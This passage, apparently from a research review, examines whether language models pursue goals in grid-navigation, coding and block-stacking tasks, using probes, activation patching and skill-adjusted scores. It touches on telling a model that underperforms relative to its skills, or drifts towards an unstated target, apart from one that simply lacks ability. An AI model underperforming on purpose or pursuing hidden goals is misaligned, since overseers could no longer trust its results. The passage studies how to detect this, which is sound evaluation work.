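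On these grids, the decoded map disagrees with only about one in six of the model's correct moves, yet it agrees with more than half of its mistakes. Errors in the map and errors in the moves therefore tend to occur together. This could be because the model relies on a faulty map, or because some grids are hard both for the model to solve and for the probe to decode. In the second case, a very inaccurate map would still recommend some of the same wrong moves by luck. Comparing the model's mistakes with maps decoded from other, equally hard grids would show how often that happens.

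Arghal and colleagues got better agreement when they allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans with several possible positions in mind. But each extra position can only add to the moves that count as right, so agreement would have improved whatever the model was doing.

The match between the model's moves and its map is therefore only weak evidence that the model pursues the goal, since a route-finding program with a fixed rule would match its own map perfectly. Fetching the key before going to the door is better evidence, because the model had to delay approaching the goal in order to reach it.

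### Information that the model may not use

A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use, and it can also miss information that the activations contain. For example, by the end of its reasoning GPT-OSS-20B assigns a probability close to 1 to one move, yet the probe recovers that move only two times in three.

Arghal and colleagues ran the model on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and swapped activations between the runs, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze mouse. Replacing activations in a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 trials, whereas editing one channel was often enough to redirect the mouse. Replacing the activations in every layer at the tokens that describe the grid did change the move, but that is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid. The decoded map is therefore still only known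 to correlate with the model's choices.

Luo and colleagues found that the same model can have the information it needs and still choose badly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 5-by-5 grids, showing it only the four neighbouring squares and whatever it had already discovered. It reached the goal within 24 steps on 54.6% of the grids. A linear probe, trained on the model's activations to predict the distance to the goal after each move, ranked a best move first in 99.7% of the situations tested, but the model chose a best move in only 62.3%. When the probe ranked a best move first and the model chose a worse one, a faulty internal map is an unlikely explanation, because the activations already contained the information needed to choose a better move.

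Luo and colleagues then altered the activations the way they normally change when one move becomes better than another. The model succeeded on 64 of 100 test grids, up from 58, which suggests that the information can influence its choice. However, the system also replaced any move into a known wall with the valid move the probe rated best, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

Programming tasks provide stronger causal evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of small tasks to carry out in order. They identified attention heads (parts of the network that fetch information from earlier in the text) that carry a description of the next task. When they made 250 of these heads read a different list, the model carried out the next task on that list about 94% of the time, even when it had to write in another programming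 language. This fits acting on a goal better than repeating a memorised sequence of words. But they also found that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle, whereas James's Romeo persists when he meets a wall.

### Allowing for a lack of skill

Everitt and colleagues allow for differences in ability without looking inside the network. They separately measure each skill that a task requires, and use the results to predict how well the model could do the whole task.

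| Task | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|
| Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Divide the blocks and then build the towers | The same, plus building |
| Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

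In the last two tasks, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared as distractions. The score is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement that full use of its skills would bring. To estimate how tall a tower those skills allow, Everitt and colleagues added errors to the blocks' true heights, matching the size of the errors the model made when it only had to estimate heights. They then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, recorded their true combined height, and repeated this 10,000 times.

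A model's score can differ a good deal from its success at the task. No model divided and built the towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when building was its only task, but it did no better than the others at the whole task, so it scored lower. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its skills allowed.

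We could apply the same formula to the grids. On the 15-by-15 grids, GPT-OSS-20B makes the right move about 79% of the time. Suppose random moves are right 35% of the time. If separate tests of how well the model reads a grid and plans a route led us to expect 80% accuracy, it would score (79 − 35) ÷ (80 − 35) = 0.98. If they led us to expect 95%, it would score 0.73. So the same mistakes could come from a model doing nearly as well as it can or from one doing much worse than it can.

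The result also depends on what counts as a skill. On Luo and colleagues' grids, a probe can find a best move in almost every situation. If that counts as a skill, the model uses its abilities poorly. If only its answers to direct questions count, it may be using its abilities as well as it can. Everitt and colleagues take the second approach, which seems fairer because a model can't use information it can't retrieve. But this assumes that the model understands how its separate skills fit together. They checked the records and found that it nearly always did, but a model that didn't would seem unmotivated because it lacked a plan.

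### What a wrong turn shows

The format of a maze can change how often a model solves it without changing the model's goal. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes in two forms, as a list of connected squares and as rows of symbols. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5-by-5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the rows of symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the list, solved 78% with that instruction and almost none without it. The task was the same each time, so the additional failures probably came from difficulty reading the maze or working out a route. GPT-OSS-20B also read its grids as rows of symbols, so some of its mistakes may have the same cause.

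When Arghal and colleagues hid the distant parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, made all of these mistakes except walking into walls. Its written reasoning was mostly about the current square and contained little about earlier moves. All the models in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models navigate.

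A single wrong turn by a model that navigates poorly is almost no evidence that it lacks the goal. The model may have misread the grid, planned badly, failed to use information it had, or picked an unlikely move by chance, since these models choose partly at random. The direction of many mistakes is more informative. If they go in all directions, the most likely explanation is a lack of skill, but if they lead towards a useless key more often than chance would predict, something besides the stated goal is influencing the model.

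Changing the instruction would test this more directly. In the two-path grid, an experimenter could ask the model to avoid the key, or make the key the destination and leave the goal symbol as a decoy. A model that acts on its instructions should change course each time and make about as many mistakes as before. If the model kept drifting towards the key when instructed to avoid it, poor navigation would no longer be a good explanation.
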